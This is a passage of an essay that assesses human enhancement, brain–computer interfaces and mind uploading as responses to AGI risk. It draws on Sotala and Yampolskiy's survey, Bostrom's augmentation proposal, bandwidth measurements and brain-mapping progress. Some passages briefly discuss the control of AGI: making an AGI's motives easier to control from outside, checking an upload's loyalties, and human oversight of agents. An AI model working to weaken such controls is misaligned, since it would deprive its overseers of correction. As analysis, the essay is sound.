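| Deliberate weaknesses in an AGI's motives | Make the AGI easier to control from outside | It only supports other controls |

On this reading, the medium term is the period before anyone can guarantee the safety of AGIs that act freely. A measure that worked for twenty years and then failed would be valuable if safe AGI took fifteen years to develop, and close to worthless if it took fifty. Sotala and Yampolskiy agree with those who see research on safe AGI as the primary solution. Enhancement would give that research more time, perhaps by letting an uploaded team work far faster than everyone else.

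The phrase "merging with machines" makes the endorsement look broader than it is. The survey's introduction uses it for everything discussed under enhancement, but the survey singles out uploading as the most promising form, and its conclusion mentions no other. Researchers could record everything that happened in an uploaded brain and change any part of it without surgery. A brain that stayed partly biological could run no faster than its biological part allowed. Citing the survey in support of brain implants would therefore be a misreading. In 2012 Yampolskiy had thought the cyborg option especially feasible. In the longer survey, the preference has moved from implants to uploads, though this does not directly contradict him, since implants could be easier to make and still less useful.

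Their support for uploading has limits too. Sotala and Yampolskiy worry that uploading research might lead to AGI before anyone makes an upload, that competition might change what uploads value, and that some uploads might be untrustworthy from the start. They give a partial answer to each worry. The research might not speed up AGI very much, the effects of competition might be milder than they seem, and people might develop ways to make uploads more trustworthy. They conclude that uploading "might still turn out to be a useful tool". Since they rank uploading among the five most promising proposals, such faint praise suggests that they expected little from the other four.

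The main objection had also changed since 2012, when Yampolskiy worried that people would win but lose their humanity. The longer survey describes many ways in which enhancement might change human values, but takes no position on changes that are not obviously catastrophic. It notes that values have changed between generations before, and leaves readers to decide which changes would be bad. It mostly questions whether enhancement would come in time and keep working.

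### From the 2012 draft to the 2017 book

The survey's treatment of enhancement changed very little across its several versions. In November 2012, Sotala, Yampolskiy and Muehlhauser (2012) opened a draft to public comment for one week. The draft already sorted proposals into the same three classes as later versions: societal proposals, external constraints, and AGIs that are safe by design. Sotala said its comments on the proposals reflected roughly the Singularity Institute's point of view. The institute existed to promote Friendly AI, so its researchers had no obvious reason to overpraise a rival approach, which makes the later praise for merging somewhat more credible.

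Muehlhauser was no longer an author when the report came out in 2013, although the journal version thanks him for extensive help. In *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, a post on his website, Sotala wrote that he had done the vast majority of the work and called the report the first comprehensive survey of the field. With more than 250 references, it was too long for a journal, so MIRI published it. *Physica Scripta* did publish a 33-page version in 2014.

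*The Technological Singularity* (Callaghan, Miller and colleagues, 2017) included the survey again, split into one chapter on the risks and another on the responses. The chapter on responses keeps the three classes and still recommends merging with machines. The most noticeable difference is that the medium-term proposals are now called short-term. This may be only a change of wording, since the other recommendations are much the same. Taken literally, "short-term" is an odd description of merging with machines, because the best form of that proposal was uploading, and nobody could upload a human brain in 2017 or can now.

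The three classes may have lasted partly because of timing. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, after Sotala and Yampolskiy had written their article. In a footnote, they acknowledged that the book was important but said they had not had time to take proper account of it. The 2017 chapter cites the book but keeps the old scheme, although Bostrom had classified enhancement differently.

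### Bostrom's augmentation

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom divides the ways of making a superintelligence safe into two groups. Capability control limits what it can do, for instance by confining it. Motivation selection shapes what it wants, and he describes four methods:

- Direct specification gives the machine explicit rules or goals.
- Domesticity gives it modest goals, so that it has little reason to interfere with the wider world.
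- Indirect normativity gives it a procedure for working out the right values, such as finding what people would want if they knew more.
- Augmentation starts with a mind whose motives are already acceptable and makes that mind superintelligent.

Augmentation could start with an upload, a biologically enhanced person, a person with a brain–computer interface, or an organisation. Bostrom thought some of these much more plausible than others and was sceptical about brain implants. Augmentation does not apply to an AI written from scratch, because such an AI has no acceptable motives to begin with.

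Two imaginary cases show how augmentation differs from parity. If a laboratory made one kind and careful scientist superintelligent, and no one else, this would succeed as augmentation, provided that she stayed kind, but fail as a plan for parity, because everyone else would be far less capable than she is and would depend on her goodwill. If a government made every citizen slightly cleverer, that would be a small step towards parity, but it would not produce a superintelligence, let alone one with good motives.

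Augmentation therefore does not rely on two of the premises behind parity, that enhancement will reach many people and that minds of equal ability will be safe from one another. But it depends far more on the first person enhanced. Under parity, a selfish person with great abilities would still live among equals who could restrain them. The laboratory's scientist would have no equals, so a small fault in her character, or a change in her values as her intelligence grew, could affect everyone. Vinge's reviewer, who feared a "sinister elite", would probably have objected even more to giving one person such power.

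The scientist might never get to act on her good motives if someone else built a dangerous AGI first. If she became superintelligent first, she would still have to stop dangerous AGIs or prevent anyone from building them to meet Sotala and Yampolskiy's standard. Bostrom accepted that people might not be free to choose augmentation on its merits, since it depends on which technology first produces a superintelligence. Judging its merits would still help people decide which technologies to encourage in the meantime.

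The case for augmentation becomes stronger as other ways of choosing an AI's motives look worse. A human starts with familiar motives, whereas programmers might have to get an AI's goals right on the first attempt. But Bostrom pointed out that human motives are complicated and poorly understood, and might not survive an enormous increase in intelligence. A well-designed AI might seem stranger than an enhanced human but be easier to inspect, and its designers might be able to prove some facts about how it would behave.

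Augmentation also brings enhancement much closer to Friendly AI. Supporters of augmentation, unlike supporters of parity, accept that a superintelligence must have good goals, and they disagree with advocates of Friendly AI only about where those goals should come from. Chalmers counts an upload as artificial intelligence, so by his definition an upload that became superintelligent and remained good for humanity would practically be a Friendly AI, even though nobody had programmed it to be friendly.

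### Whether "societal" was the right class

"Societal" reasonably describes the parity argument, because parity depends on how many people in a society receive an enhancement and how they then live alongside AGIs. The label also suits the argument that enhancement would produce abler researchers, since this would change who works on the problem and leave the AGI's design to be settled later. Yampolskiy's earlier label, "indirect solutions", was less useful because it grouped a plan to equip people against the machines with the hope that the machines would keep people as pets.

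Uploading fits poorly among the societal proposals, where Sotala and Yampolskiy put it. They class human-like AGI, which copies mechanisms from the human brain, as an internal constraint. Uploading copies a particular brain, but both would produce a mind that runs on a computer and works roughly as a human mind does. Sotala and Yampolskiy's chief worry about human-like AGI is that the copy might not be exact enough to reproduce human values. An upload is an attempt at a more exact copy, so they should naturally have compared the two. Instead, they put human-like AGI on the long-term list and uploading on the medium-term one.

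The reason for the separation is that an engineer who builds a human-like AGI can, at least in principle, choose which human traits to include, while an upload has all the traits of its original. An upload also has a person's memories and perhaps a person's legal rights, which are matters for society. But either could become superintelligent, and people would then need to know its goals.

Despite the label, the authors do ask about values. Two of their three questions about enhancement are whether people would remain human and whether evolutionary pressures would change them. The label's influence is clearer in their discussion of uploads as defenders of society. They note that philosophers disagree about whether an upload would be conscious or would be the same person as the original, but say this may not matter much for AGI risk, because a population of uploads working to protect people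 from AGIs would be helpful even if its members were unconscious or were different individuals.

That is true as long as the uploads go on protecting people. An upload that differed from its original might also have different loyalties, and anyone relying on it would need to check them before giving it any power. The designer of an AGI must make the same check, which is a good reason to class uploading with AGI design. The same goes for a merger in which the machine does most of the thinking. An implant that only lets its owner send messages faster can stay with the societal proposals, because it changes neither the person's motives nor the machine's.

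## Brain–computer interfaces and how much they can carry

Most of the brain–computer interfaces (BCIs) now in clinical trials let a person who cannot move or speak send commands to a machine, and a few send simple sensations to the brain. Musk, Altman and Kurzweil expect faster versions to do much more, and whether they are right depends on what a BCI can carry.

### From a neuron to a cursor

A BCI that reads from the brain works in four stages. A sensor picks up a physical trace of brain activity, and electronics turn it into a digital signal. A program called a decoder uses the signal to estimate what the user is trying to do. The estimate then goes to a computer or a robotic arm as a command.

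A surgeon places Neuralink's implant in the skull and a robot inserts its flexible electrodes into the brain, according to Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026). When a neuron fires, it produces a brief electrical pulse, or spike, which a nearby electrode registers as a change in voltage. To calibrate the decoder, the user watches a cursor and tries to move a hand in the same way, while the software records which electrodes become more active for each direction. The decoder can then estimate the direction from the electrodes' activity, many times a second. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), drawing on the company's own publications, reports that the electrodes sit in areas that control the hands and arms, and that after a few minutes participants stop thinking about their hands and just steer the cursor.

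Movement implants work because the brain often goes on planning movements after an injury has cut the route to the muscles. A speech implant records from the areas that control the lips, tongue and larynx. Its decoder estimates which sounds the person is trying to make, and a language model picks the most likely words. Both devices decode intended movements, so neither has to identify abstract thoughts.

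To send information to the brain, a computer converts it, perhaps from a camera or a touch sensor, into a pattern of electrical pulses that electrodes deliver to neurons. Writing to the brain is harder than reading from it. A decoder can learn from thousands of examples which activity goes with which movement, and its mistakes do little harm. A device that writes must produce activity that the brain can interpret, but each pulse excites nearby neurons whether or not they are relevant to the message.

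Sensors can sit outside the head, but they pick up less detail there because bone and skin weaken the brain's electrical signals, as Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026) explains. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* reports that people pointing at targets with Brainfingers, a headband, managed only 0.3 to 0.5 bits per second, compared with 4.8 to 6.4 with a mouse. Implants pick up more detail, but from less of the brain. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) estimates that 1,000 electrodes capture at most 0.001 per cent of it. Aleph is developing a rival to implants, but nobody disputes that electrodes sample only a tiny part of the brain. That is enough to move a cursor, because the relevant neurons lie close together, but it might not be enough to follow a train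 of thought.

### How to measure the speed of a link

Researchers often test a BCI by asking its user to pick targets from a grid, such as the letters of an on-screen keyboard. They can then calculate the achieved bit rate:

B = log₂(N − 1) × (correct − wrong) / time

N is the number of targets, "correct" and "wrong" count the user's selections, and the time is in seconds. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options, so choosing among 32 takes five bits. The formula uses N − 1 because one target counts as a delete key, which repairs mistakes but adds nothing to the message. Wrong selections are subtracted because the user has to press delete once for each.

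Suppose a user with 36 targets makes 33 correct selections and 3 wrong ones in 60 seconds, which leaves 30 net correct selections. The logarithm of 35 to base 2 is about 5.13, so the rate is 5.13 × 30 / 60, or about 2.6 bits per second. Doubling the number of targets to 72 would add only about one bit to each selection and raise the rate to 3.1, if the user kept the same pace. A user who got half the selections wrong would have a rate of zero at any speed.

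The method of reading brain signals also limits the rate. Some spellers that work from outside the skull flash groups of letters and look for the brain's response, about 300 milliseconds after the letter the user wants has flashed. *Near-optimal P300 speller performance using large language models* calculates that a perfect selection from 36 targets conveys 5.17 bits if none is reserved as a delete key. Each selection takes at least 1.5 seconds or, more realistically, 3, so such a speller could carry no more than about 3.4 bits per second, and probably less than 2.

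Bit rates from different tests are hard to compare. The formula treats every target as equally likely, which is fair when a computer picks targets at random. Letters in English text are much more predictable. A reader who sees "q" can guess that "u" comes next, so the "u" conveys almost no information. A person could therefore get a high bit rate by clicking on squares and still write slowly.

### What implants have achieved

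Neuralink reports cursor control about as fast as an ordinary mouse. According to Tesla Mag, the company had 21 participants in January 2026. Several had reached 8 to 10 bits per second, which Neuralink gives as the average for an able-bodied person with a mouse, and one, Nick, had passed 10 in his first week. Participants typed up to 40 words per minute by imagining movements of ten fingers that stood for letters. In the first patient, Noland Arbaugh, some electrode threads had pulled back from the brain. After the company changed its methods, the signal improved in 18 of the next 20 participants. Neuralink also says the device has caused no serious adverse events. These figures come from the company and reflect its best users more than its average ones.

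By 25 November 2026, Neuralink counted more than 30 participants. That day it announced that the US Food and Drug Administration would let it start a trial in people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. Companies use this kind of trial to seek approval for a device. Silverman (2026) points out in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that permission to run the trial is not approval of the implant, which remains experimental.

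Speech implants have improved quickly. In 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues decoded the attempted speech of a woman with ALS at 62 words per minute. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) puts that at half the speed of an advanced typist. With a vocabulary of 125,000 words, the decoder got about one word in four wrong. The following year Nicholas Card and colleagues implanted 256 electrodes in a man with ALS and reached 97.5 per cent accuracy with a vocabulary of the same size. He conversed at about 32 words per minute.

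In 2025 Erin Kunz and colleagues decoded sentences that four participants only imagined saying. At best the system got 74 per cent of the words right. A device like that might broadcast words its user meant to keep private, so the researchers also tested a version that stayed off until the user imagined a password.

Neuralink's speech trial, VOICE, was still at the prototype stage in November 2026. Chip's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) describes home tests with one participant, who used a synthetic voice to phone his wife. New software recognised when he wanted to speak, so he no longer needed to press a button. He could also instruct Grok, an AI agent, to carry out tasks on his computer. Neuralink had not published speed or accuracy figures. The participant used Grok as an external tool, although the headline says that Neuralink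 connected a human brain to artificial intelligence.

All these results come from people with severe disabilities, for whom 32 words per minute may restore ordinary conversation. A healthy person giving a presentation speaks at about 160 words per minute without surgery.

Devices that write to the brain have done less. Cochlear implants are the most widely used. Other devices stimulate the brain to control epilepsy or Parkinson's disease, but this stimulation regulates brain activity and does not give the patient information. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) cites an experiment in which electrical stimulation supplied a sense of touch and improved a user's control of a robotic arm.

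Artificial vision has a mixed record. In 2025 Frank Holz and colleagues reported a trial of a small light-sensitive implant under the retina, which works with camera glasses. Of the 32 people with damaged central vision tested after a year, 26 could see meaningfully better, and many could read letters again. Zheng and Meister's 2024 judgement that decades of work on eye implants had been altogether unsuccessful, since all the patients were still legally blind, now looks too harsh. Neuralink wants to bypass the eye and stimulate the brain directly. Its *Clinical Trials* page still lists the human study as "upcoming", and the only result reported there is a first implant in a blind cat. All these devices can convey facts or ideas only through the senses.

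### Merge Labs and its plan to avoid surgery

Altman's company, Merge Labs, hopes to reach the brain without electrodes. It launched publicly on 15 January 2026 with an unusually large first round of funding. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) cites two figures for the round, $252 million from Bloomberg and $250 million from TechCrunch. Besides OpenAI, the investors included Bain Capital and Gabe Newell, who made his fortune in video games. TechInformed's *OpenAI backs Merge Labs in $250m seed round led by Sam Altman* reports that the deal valued the company at roughly $850 million. OpenAI was therefore investing in a company that its own chief executive, Altman, had co-founded in a personal capacity.

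OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) describes Merge's long-term mission as "bridging biological and artificial intelligence" through interfaces with much higher bandwidth. AI would interpret the user's intent from limited, noisy signals. Dohler's *OpenAI Backs Merge Labs* cites a WIRED report that Merge plans to use ultrasound to read and alter brain activity. Merge also talks of connecting with neurons through molecules instead of electrodes. One of its founders, Mikhail Shapiro, previously developed proteins that make cells visible to ultrasound. If Merge uses this approach, its users may avoid brain surgery but need gene therapy.

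Ultrasound can detect brain activity because active neurons need more blood. The device sends high-frequency sound into the head, and echoes from moving red blood cells show where the blood is flowing and how fast. This covers far more of the brain than electrodes do, in finer detail than sensors on the scalp. But blood flow takes a second or more to respond to neurons firing, and each point in the image contains many thousands of neurons, so the method might show which parts of the brain are active but cannot follow individual spikes.

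The skull is a further obstacle. Aleph says the best results with this kind of ultrasound came from people or animals with part of the skull removed. In June 2026 it published what it called the most detailed ultrasound image yet taken of blood vessels in a living human brain through an intact skull. The image is a step towards a wearable device, but it shows blood vessels, not neural activity.

Merge was still in an early research phase when it announced its funding, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman raises $252 million for brain computer interface venture*, and Infobae reported in October 2026 that it had not said which applications it would offer. Most evidence for its approach comes from its founders' previous organisation, the non-profit Forest Neurotech. Forest Neurotech worked with medical centres in Los Angeles and used ultrasound to detect hearing-related brain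 signals in people with brain injuries. Detecting that someone is hearing something falls far short of high bandwidth. The company seems to recognise this, since Hypebeast's *OpenAI Leads $252 Million USD Bet on Sam Atlamn's Merge Labs* says that it is planning over decades, starting with medical uses.

### Bostrom's objections to the bandwidth argument

Musk wants faster links because he believes slow ones hold people back. Kurzweil made a similar case in September 2026, when he became an adviser to Subsense, a start-up that wants to send nanoparticles into the brain through the nose and control them with a magnetic headset. International Business Times' *AI Pioneer Ray Kurzweil Joins Startup Building Brain Interface* reports that he called smartphones a barrier between people and the full power of AI, and said he wanted to merge the phone with the brain. The headset on display was a non-working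 mock-up.

The bandwidth argument depends on the bottleneck being between the brain and the machine. If it is inside the brain, a faster link will make little difference. Bostrom thought it was inside the brain, and in the second chapter of *Superintelligence* he gave several reasons to doubt that brain implants would produce superintelligence.

Bostrom's first objection was the risk of surgery. Implanting electrodes can cause infection, bleeding and cognitive decline, and the electrodes can move out of place. A paralysed patient may reasonably accept those risks, but a healthy person can get most of the same benefits from a screen and a keyboard. Neuralink's claim to have caused no serious harm so far is encouraging, though a few dozen patients are too few to rule out rare complications. This is his weakest objection in the long run, because a device like the one Merge is planning might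 avoid surgery.

Bostrom's next objection, that people already have a fast connection into the brain, is harder to answer. He put the output of the retina at nearly 10 million bits per second, and a large part of the brain specialises in making sense of it. He argued that sending in more data would not help people think or learn faster unless the parts of the brain that interpret the data also improved. Sending a page of mathematics directly to a student's brain, for example, would save the fraction of a second the page takes to reach the eye, but not the hour the student may need to understand it.

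Bostrom also pointed out that brains have no common code. Computers can exchange files because they use standard formats, but each brain develops its own way of representing ideas, depending on the person's experience. Simply wiring two brains together would therefore not transfer thoughts between them. People solve this problem with language, by putting their thoughts into words that others understand. A machine might translate instead, but it would have to recognise what a pattern of firing meant in one brain and produce a pattern with the same meaning in another. Bostrom suspected that building such a translator would be as hard as building AGI. If so, it would come too late to protect anyone from AGI.

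Recent work at Neuralink suggests that brains have more in common than this, at least when they control movement. The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* (2026) describes an experiment in which engineers took a model trained on recordings from the company's ninth participant and adapted it to the second, leaving 99 per cent of its internal settings unchanged. The adapted model performed better than the decoder the second participant was already using. But moving a cursor is a simple task that most people plan in similar ways. People's brains have no such shared pattern for the idea of inflation or the memory of a friend, and a merger would have to exchange thoughts of that kind.

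### Ten bits per second

Bostrom was concerned mostly with information going into the brain. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, argue that the brain's output is limited too. They reviewed nearly a century of measurements and concluded that human behaviour conveys information at about 10 bits per second.

They ask how many different actions a person could have taken in a given time, counting only differences that matter to the task. An advanced typist writes 120 words per minute, which at five characters per word is ten keystrokes per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. Hitting a key slightly harder adds no information, because it doesn't change the text.

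Slow fingers might be what limits typists, so Zheng and Meister looked for tasks that separate taking information in from acting on it. In one contest, players study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so a player has to absorb about 65 bits. A recent record-holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, absorbing 11.8 bits per second without turning any faces, and needed only slightly longer to solve it. If slow hands were the main limit, solving should have taken far longer than studying.

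| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 5 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Playing the video game StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 12 |
| Listening to English | 13 |
| Memorising the order of a pack of cards | 18 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking, in 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

As the table shows, 10 bits per second is only a rough figure, partly because researchers count in different ways. *What Needs to be Known* (2025), a paper on animal communication, puts speech at 39 bits per second when researchers count sounds but about 13 when they count words. Even the higher figure is far below the 1.6 billion bits per second that Zheng and Meister estimate the light-sensitive cells of one eye can transmit, so the brain discards nearly everything it receives before a person acts.

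Zheng and Meister also propose a reason people find this hard to believe. People do or think one thing at a time, but because they could do or think any of about a thousand things in the next second, it feels as if all of them were going on at once. Zheng and Meister call this the "Musk illusion" and predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second however many electrodes he had, so he could use a telephone instead.

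A Neuralink user who scores 10 on a cursor test has not reached this limit, even though the numbers match. The cursor test measures how quickly someone hits targets chosen by a computer, while the estimate for typing allows for the predictability of English. With that allowance, the 40 words per minute that Neuralink reports for typing is about 3.3 bits per second.

### Replies to Zheng and Meister

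The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objects that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals that people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. He told Carl Zimmer of The New York Times that including them would give a vastly higher rate, though he considers the case for the estimate close to airtight for conscious tasks (Zimmer, 2024). His objection supports using high-bandwidth implants to restore movement, since balance needs many signals at once, but it gives little support to Musk's goal of speeding up conscious communication.

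In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle accepts most of the estimate and agrees that it undermines the hope of transcending human limits through BCIs, even though he runs the implant company Paradromics and has a commercial reason to defend fast links. He argues that a slow message can still need a detailed recording, because the few bits a person intends to send may be spread across thousands of noisy neurons. Similarly, a speed camera has to take a sharp photograph to read a number plate, although the number itself takes up hardly any data.

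Angle also argues that people care about more than getting a task done. Zheng and Meister suggest that a computer could describe the scene to a blind person, and that a paralysed person could give a robot spoken orders. Angle agrees that these are useful for now, but says no sighted person would trade sight for a commentary. He is right, and this is a good reason to build better implants for patients, but it doesn't give us reason to expect implants to help healthy people compete with AGI.

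Jiang, a biomedical engineer, raises the more serious possibility that the brain contains a faster stream of plans or meanings that never reaches the outside. The measurements can't rule this out because they all come from people using ordinary bodies. The Rubik's cube example can't either, because the player still has to show what he remembers by moving his hands. Only experiments can settle whether such a stream exists and how fast it runs.

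Even so, Jiang doubts that an interface could release much of it. He distinguishes between how much activity an interface can record, how much of that activity a decoder can interpret, and how much the person means to say. More electrodes increase the first and often the second, but the third depends on the person, who may have several words in mind and reject all but one. If the software waits for the person to confirm each message, the person's pace limits the link, but if it doesn't wait, it may send things the person would never have said. Kunz's password addresses part of this problem, but it only controls when the decoder is active, and the user still has to choose what to say.

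Better prediction can speed up communication somewhat. Phones that suggest the next word already save some typing, and a decoder with more neural data could predict further ahead. However, the more the machine fills in, the more the message depends on it, until at some point the person is only approving what an AI has written.

Zheng and Meister's number is also limited because it measures choices and not the thinking behind them. A grandmaster who spends ten minutes choosing among 30 legal chess moves produces about five bits, or less than a hundredth of a bit per second. A beginner who moves at random every second produces about five bits per second but loses the game. The rate therefore doesn't prove how well people think, whether it is low or high.

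### Talking faster and thinking better

For a healthy person, the likely gain from a faster link is modest. An implant that raised a typist's rate from 10 bits per second to 39, the rate of speech, would make the typist about four times faster, but the typist could get much of the same gain by talking to the computer. Musk's computer, at a trillion bits per second, would still be about 25 billion times faster than the person. Even Vinge's slow link for stroke patients, at 100 bits per second, would carry more than any activity in Zheng and Meister's table requires.

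AI agents make the speed of the outgoing link matter even less, since one sentence can now start hours of work. The person must then read and judge the results, and reading already runs at 28 to 45 bits per second. Someone who cannot follow an agent's reasoning at that speed would not follow it any better if it arrived faster. This weakens Musk's hope that bandwidth might solve the control problem, because an overseer has to understand what the machine is doing as well as receive the data.

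Implants may be able to improve thinking in other ways. Bostrom described an experiment on rats in which a device recorded activity in one part of the hippocampus, a region important for memory, and stimulated another part with the pattern for a particular memory. The device restored performance when researchers had blocked the natural connection between the two parts, and it could also make healthy rats better than normal at a simple memory task. In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues reported that a similar method improved recall by about a third in a small group of epilepsy patients. These devices helped because they delivered the right pattern to the right place, which required only a few dozen electrodes.

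The best argument for very high bandwidth is the connection between the brain's two halves. It contains roughly 200 million nerve fibres, and when surgeons cut them to treat severe epilepsy, each half can respond to information that does not reach the other. Two systems may therefore need a very high-bandwidth connection to think as one. If Kurzweil's artificial layers of neocortex are to be part of a person and not just a tool, they will probably need a similar connection, and 1,000 electrodes will not be enough. The estimate of 10 bits per second does not count against this, because it measures a whole person's behaviour, not the information passing between parts of the brain.

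But the two halves of a brain develop in constant contact from before birth. An adult who received a connection of the same size to a computer would have to learn how to use it. Vinge proposed experiments on animal embryos in response to this difficulty. Jiang makes a similar argument about skills. A pianist's ability depends on years of adjustment between a particular brain and a particular pair of hands, so copying the pattern of activity into someone else's brain would not produce a pianist. He leaves open whether facts and abstract ideas would be easier to write into a brain.

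A faster link by itself would therefore help people communicate, especially those who now can hardly communicate at all. To make someone think better, the machine would have to do useful thinking, and the brain would have to learn to use the results as its own. Nobody has yet shown that an adult brain can learn to do this.

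## Uploading human minds

An uploaded mind would already be running on a computer, so it would not need a link between brain and computer. Uploading would therefore avoid the difficulties that limit implants, if someone could copy a brain accurately enough. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) divides the task into three steps: scanning a brain, turning the scan into a software model, and running the model.

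### What makes a copy an emulation

A simulation of a brain behaves like the original, whatever goes on inside it. An emulation behaves like the original because the same internal process is at work. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a system whose state x changes from one moment to the next by a rule f, depending on its input I, and whose output O depends on its state:

x(t + 1) = f(I, x(t))

O(t) = g(x(t))

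A simulation has to match the outputs. An emulation also has to follow the same rule f, although it may store the states in a different form. An exact match over a long period is probably impossible, because tiny differences in a brain can grow into large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest accepting a model if its errors are smaller than the brain's own random noise.

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate the difference between emulating a person and imitating one with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it had none. This matters for safety because people would trust an upload because of the values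 it inherited, and a program can imitate a kind person's words without being kind.

Emulating a brain would not require a theory of how it thinks. A programmer can write an emulator for an old games console without knowing how to win any of the games, and can ignore the exact currents in the console's chips as long as the emulator reproduces the ones and zeros correctly. Sandberg and Bostrom call this independence "scale separation", and they assume that brains have it at some level above that of atoms. Without scale separation, uploading is probably infeasible. Most of the workshop's participants expected the right level to lie somewhere between the firing of individual neurons and the chemistry inside them.

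### Scanning the brain

With present methods, scanning a brain in enough detail destroys it. Technicians preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices a few dozen nanometres thick and image each slice with an electron microscope. The workshop settled on a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres, because the thinnest nerve fibres are only about 50 nanometres across.

The largest complete map so far covers all 166,000 neurons in the brain and nerve cord of a single male fruit fly, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*. The New Indian Express' *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain* reports that the work took about four years and found 289 neurons that only males have and 71 that only females have. Researchers have just two complete adult maps to compare, one of each sex, so they cannot yet tell how much individual flies differ. An upload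 of a particular person would have to preserve such individual differences. Januszewski and Jain (2026) announced the map for Google in September 2026 in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map*, although Zanichelli and colleagues had listed it a year earlier.

Brain mapping is much further behind in mammals. The largest densely mapped piece of a mouse brain is one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million connections. Superinteressante's *Cientistas revelam o mapa mais detalhado do cérebro de um mamífero* describes how researchers recorded the tissue's activity while the mouse was shown films, then cut it into 25,000 slices. The largest human sample is about the same size, less than a millionth of a brain, and researchers have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

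Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging a whole mouse brain would take 20 electron microscopes about five years and cost $200–300 million. Paying people to correct the automated tracing of neurons would cost another $7–21 billion. Tracing has since improved so much that, for cubic-millimetre samples, correction now costs about as much as imaging.

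The 2026 LessWrong post *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that imaging a human brain with today's electron microscopes would cost around $100 billion. Expansion microscopy swells the tissue with a gel until an ordinary light microscope can pick out individual connections. It might reduce the cost to about $4 billion if engineers can combine the best tissue preparation with much faster microscopes. The author worked with the AI model Claude and describes the calculations as rough.

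### From a wiring map to a working model

Software turns the images into a model by tracing each neuron, finding its connections and estimating how it behaves. The cost of tracing has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the first roundworm map to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. Estimating behaviour is still an unsolved problem. A model must include each connection's strength and how it changes with use, but electron microscope images show little of the chemistry responsible. In 1986, biologists published the complete wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, but nobody has yet emulated it faithfully.

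Researchers can fill some of the gaps by recording neurons in a living animal, but nobody has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. The best attempts cover about 80 per cent of a zebrafish larva's brain and about half of the roundworm's neurons. Recording a whole mammal brain may not be possible for a long time. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want to learn from small animals how a neuron's structure determines its behaviour, and apply that to maps of larger brains.

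Learning is even harder to model. A model with fixed connections might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it couldn't form lasting memories. To model learning, researchers would need to know how each kind of connection changes over hours and days, but they can image a piece of tissue in full detail only once, because the imaging destroys it. The LessWrong author thinks that an upload with slightly wrong rules for learning would still be coherent, but that its personality and emotions might drift as they do in people who take drugs for years.

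### Running the model

Models of small animals already reproduce some behaviour, though most of them cover only a few circuits or actions.

| Animal | Wiring map | What models reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | Complete, with 302 neurons | Basic movements of a simulated body |
| Zebrafish larva | Whole brain imaged, tracing unfinished | Control of eye position, and swimming in response to moving scenery |
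| Fruit fly | Complete, with 166,000 neurons in the male | Responses of circuits for feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | One cubic millimetre of cortex | Patches of cortex, with partly guessed wiring |
| Human | About one cubic millimetre of cortex | No behaviour, only tests of whether computers can handle a network that large |

Even the roundworm models fall short of emulation. The most advanced, BAAIWorm, cannot learn and does not represent any particular worm. A good test, proposed by Sandberg and Bostrom, is to train an animal, scan it, and see whether the emulation remembers the training. A model of a generic worm could not pass. Similarly, a model of a generic human brain would not help anyone who wanted to upload a person they had reason to trust.

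Sandberg and Bostrom expected the main obstacles to be computing power and money for scanning. They estimated that modelling a human brain as a network of firing neurons would take 10¹⁸ operations per second, and that also tracking electrical activity within each neuron would take 10²². They thought human emulation should be possible before mid-century if the second model was detailed enough. In 2024 researchers ran a network of 86 billion simplified neurons, about as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 graphics processors at roughly 1/120 of natural speed. They had no map of a human brain's wiring to use in the network.

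The shortage of biological data has proved the more basic problem. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle to attempting an invertebrate emulation immediately, so the lack of a faithful roundworm emulation is evidence against their mid-century date for human brain emulation. But part of the delay may come from lack of effort, since fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

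### Why uploading looked like the strongest enhancement

Sotala and Yampolskiy preferred uploading to other enhancements because it would allow full recordings, changes without surgery and faster hardware for the whole mind. Mistakes would also be easier to undo. A surgeon trying to improve someone's memory might do permanent damage, but an engineer working on an upload could restore a saved copy if a change went wrong. The engineer could also try simulated drugs.

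These advantages would make experiments easier but would not guarantee that any would work. Brains did not evolve to be easy to modify, so drastic improvements might be hard to find even after many attempts. Programmers usually write software so that they can change it later, which would give a conventionally programmed AGI an advantage over uploads. If uploads were conscious, each failed experiment would harm somebody, even if the engineer restored an earlier copy afterward.

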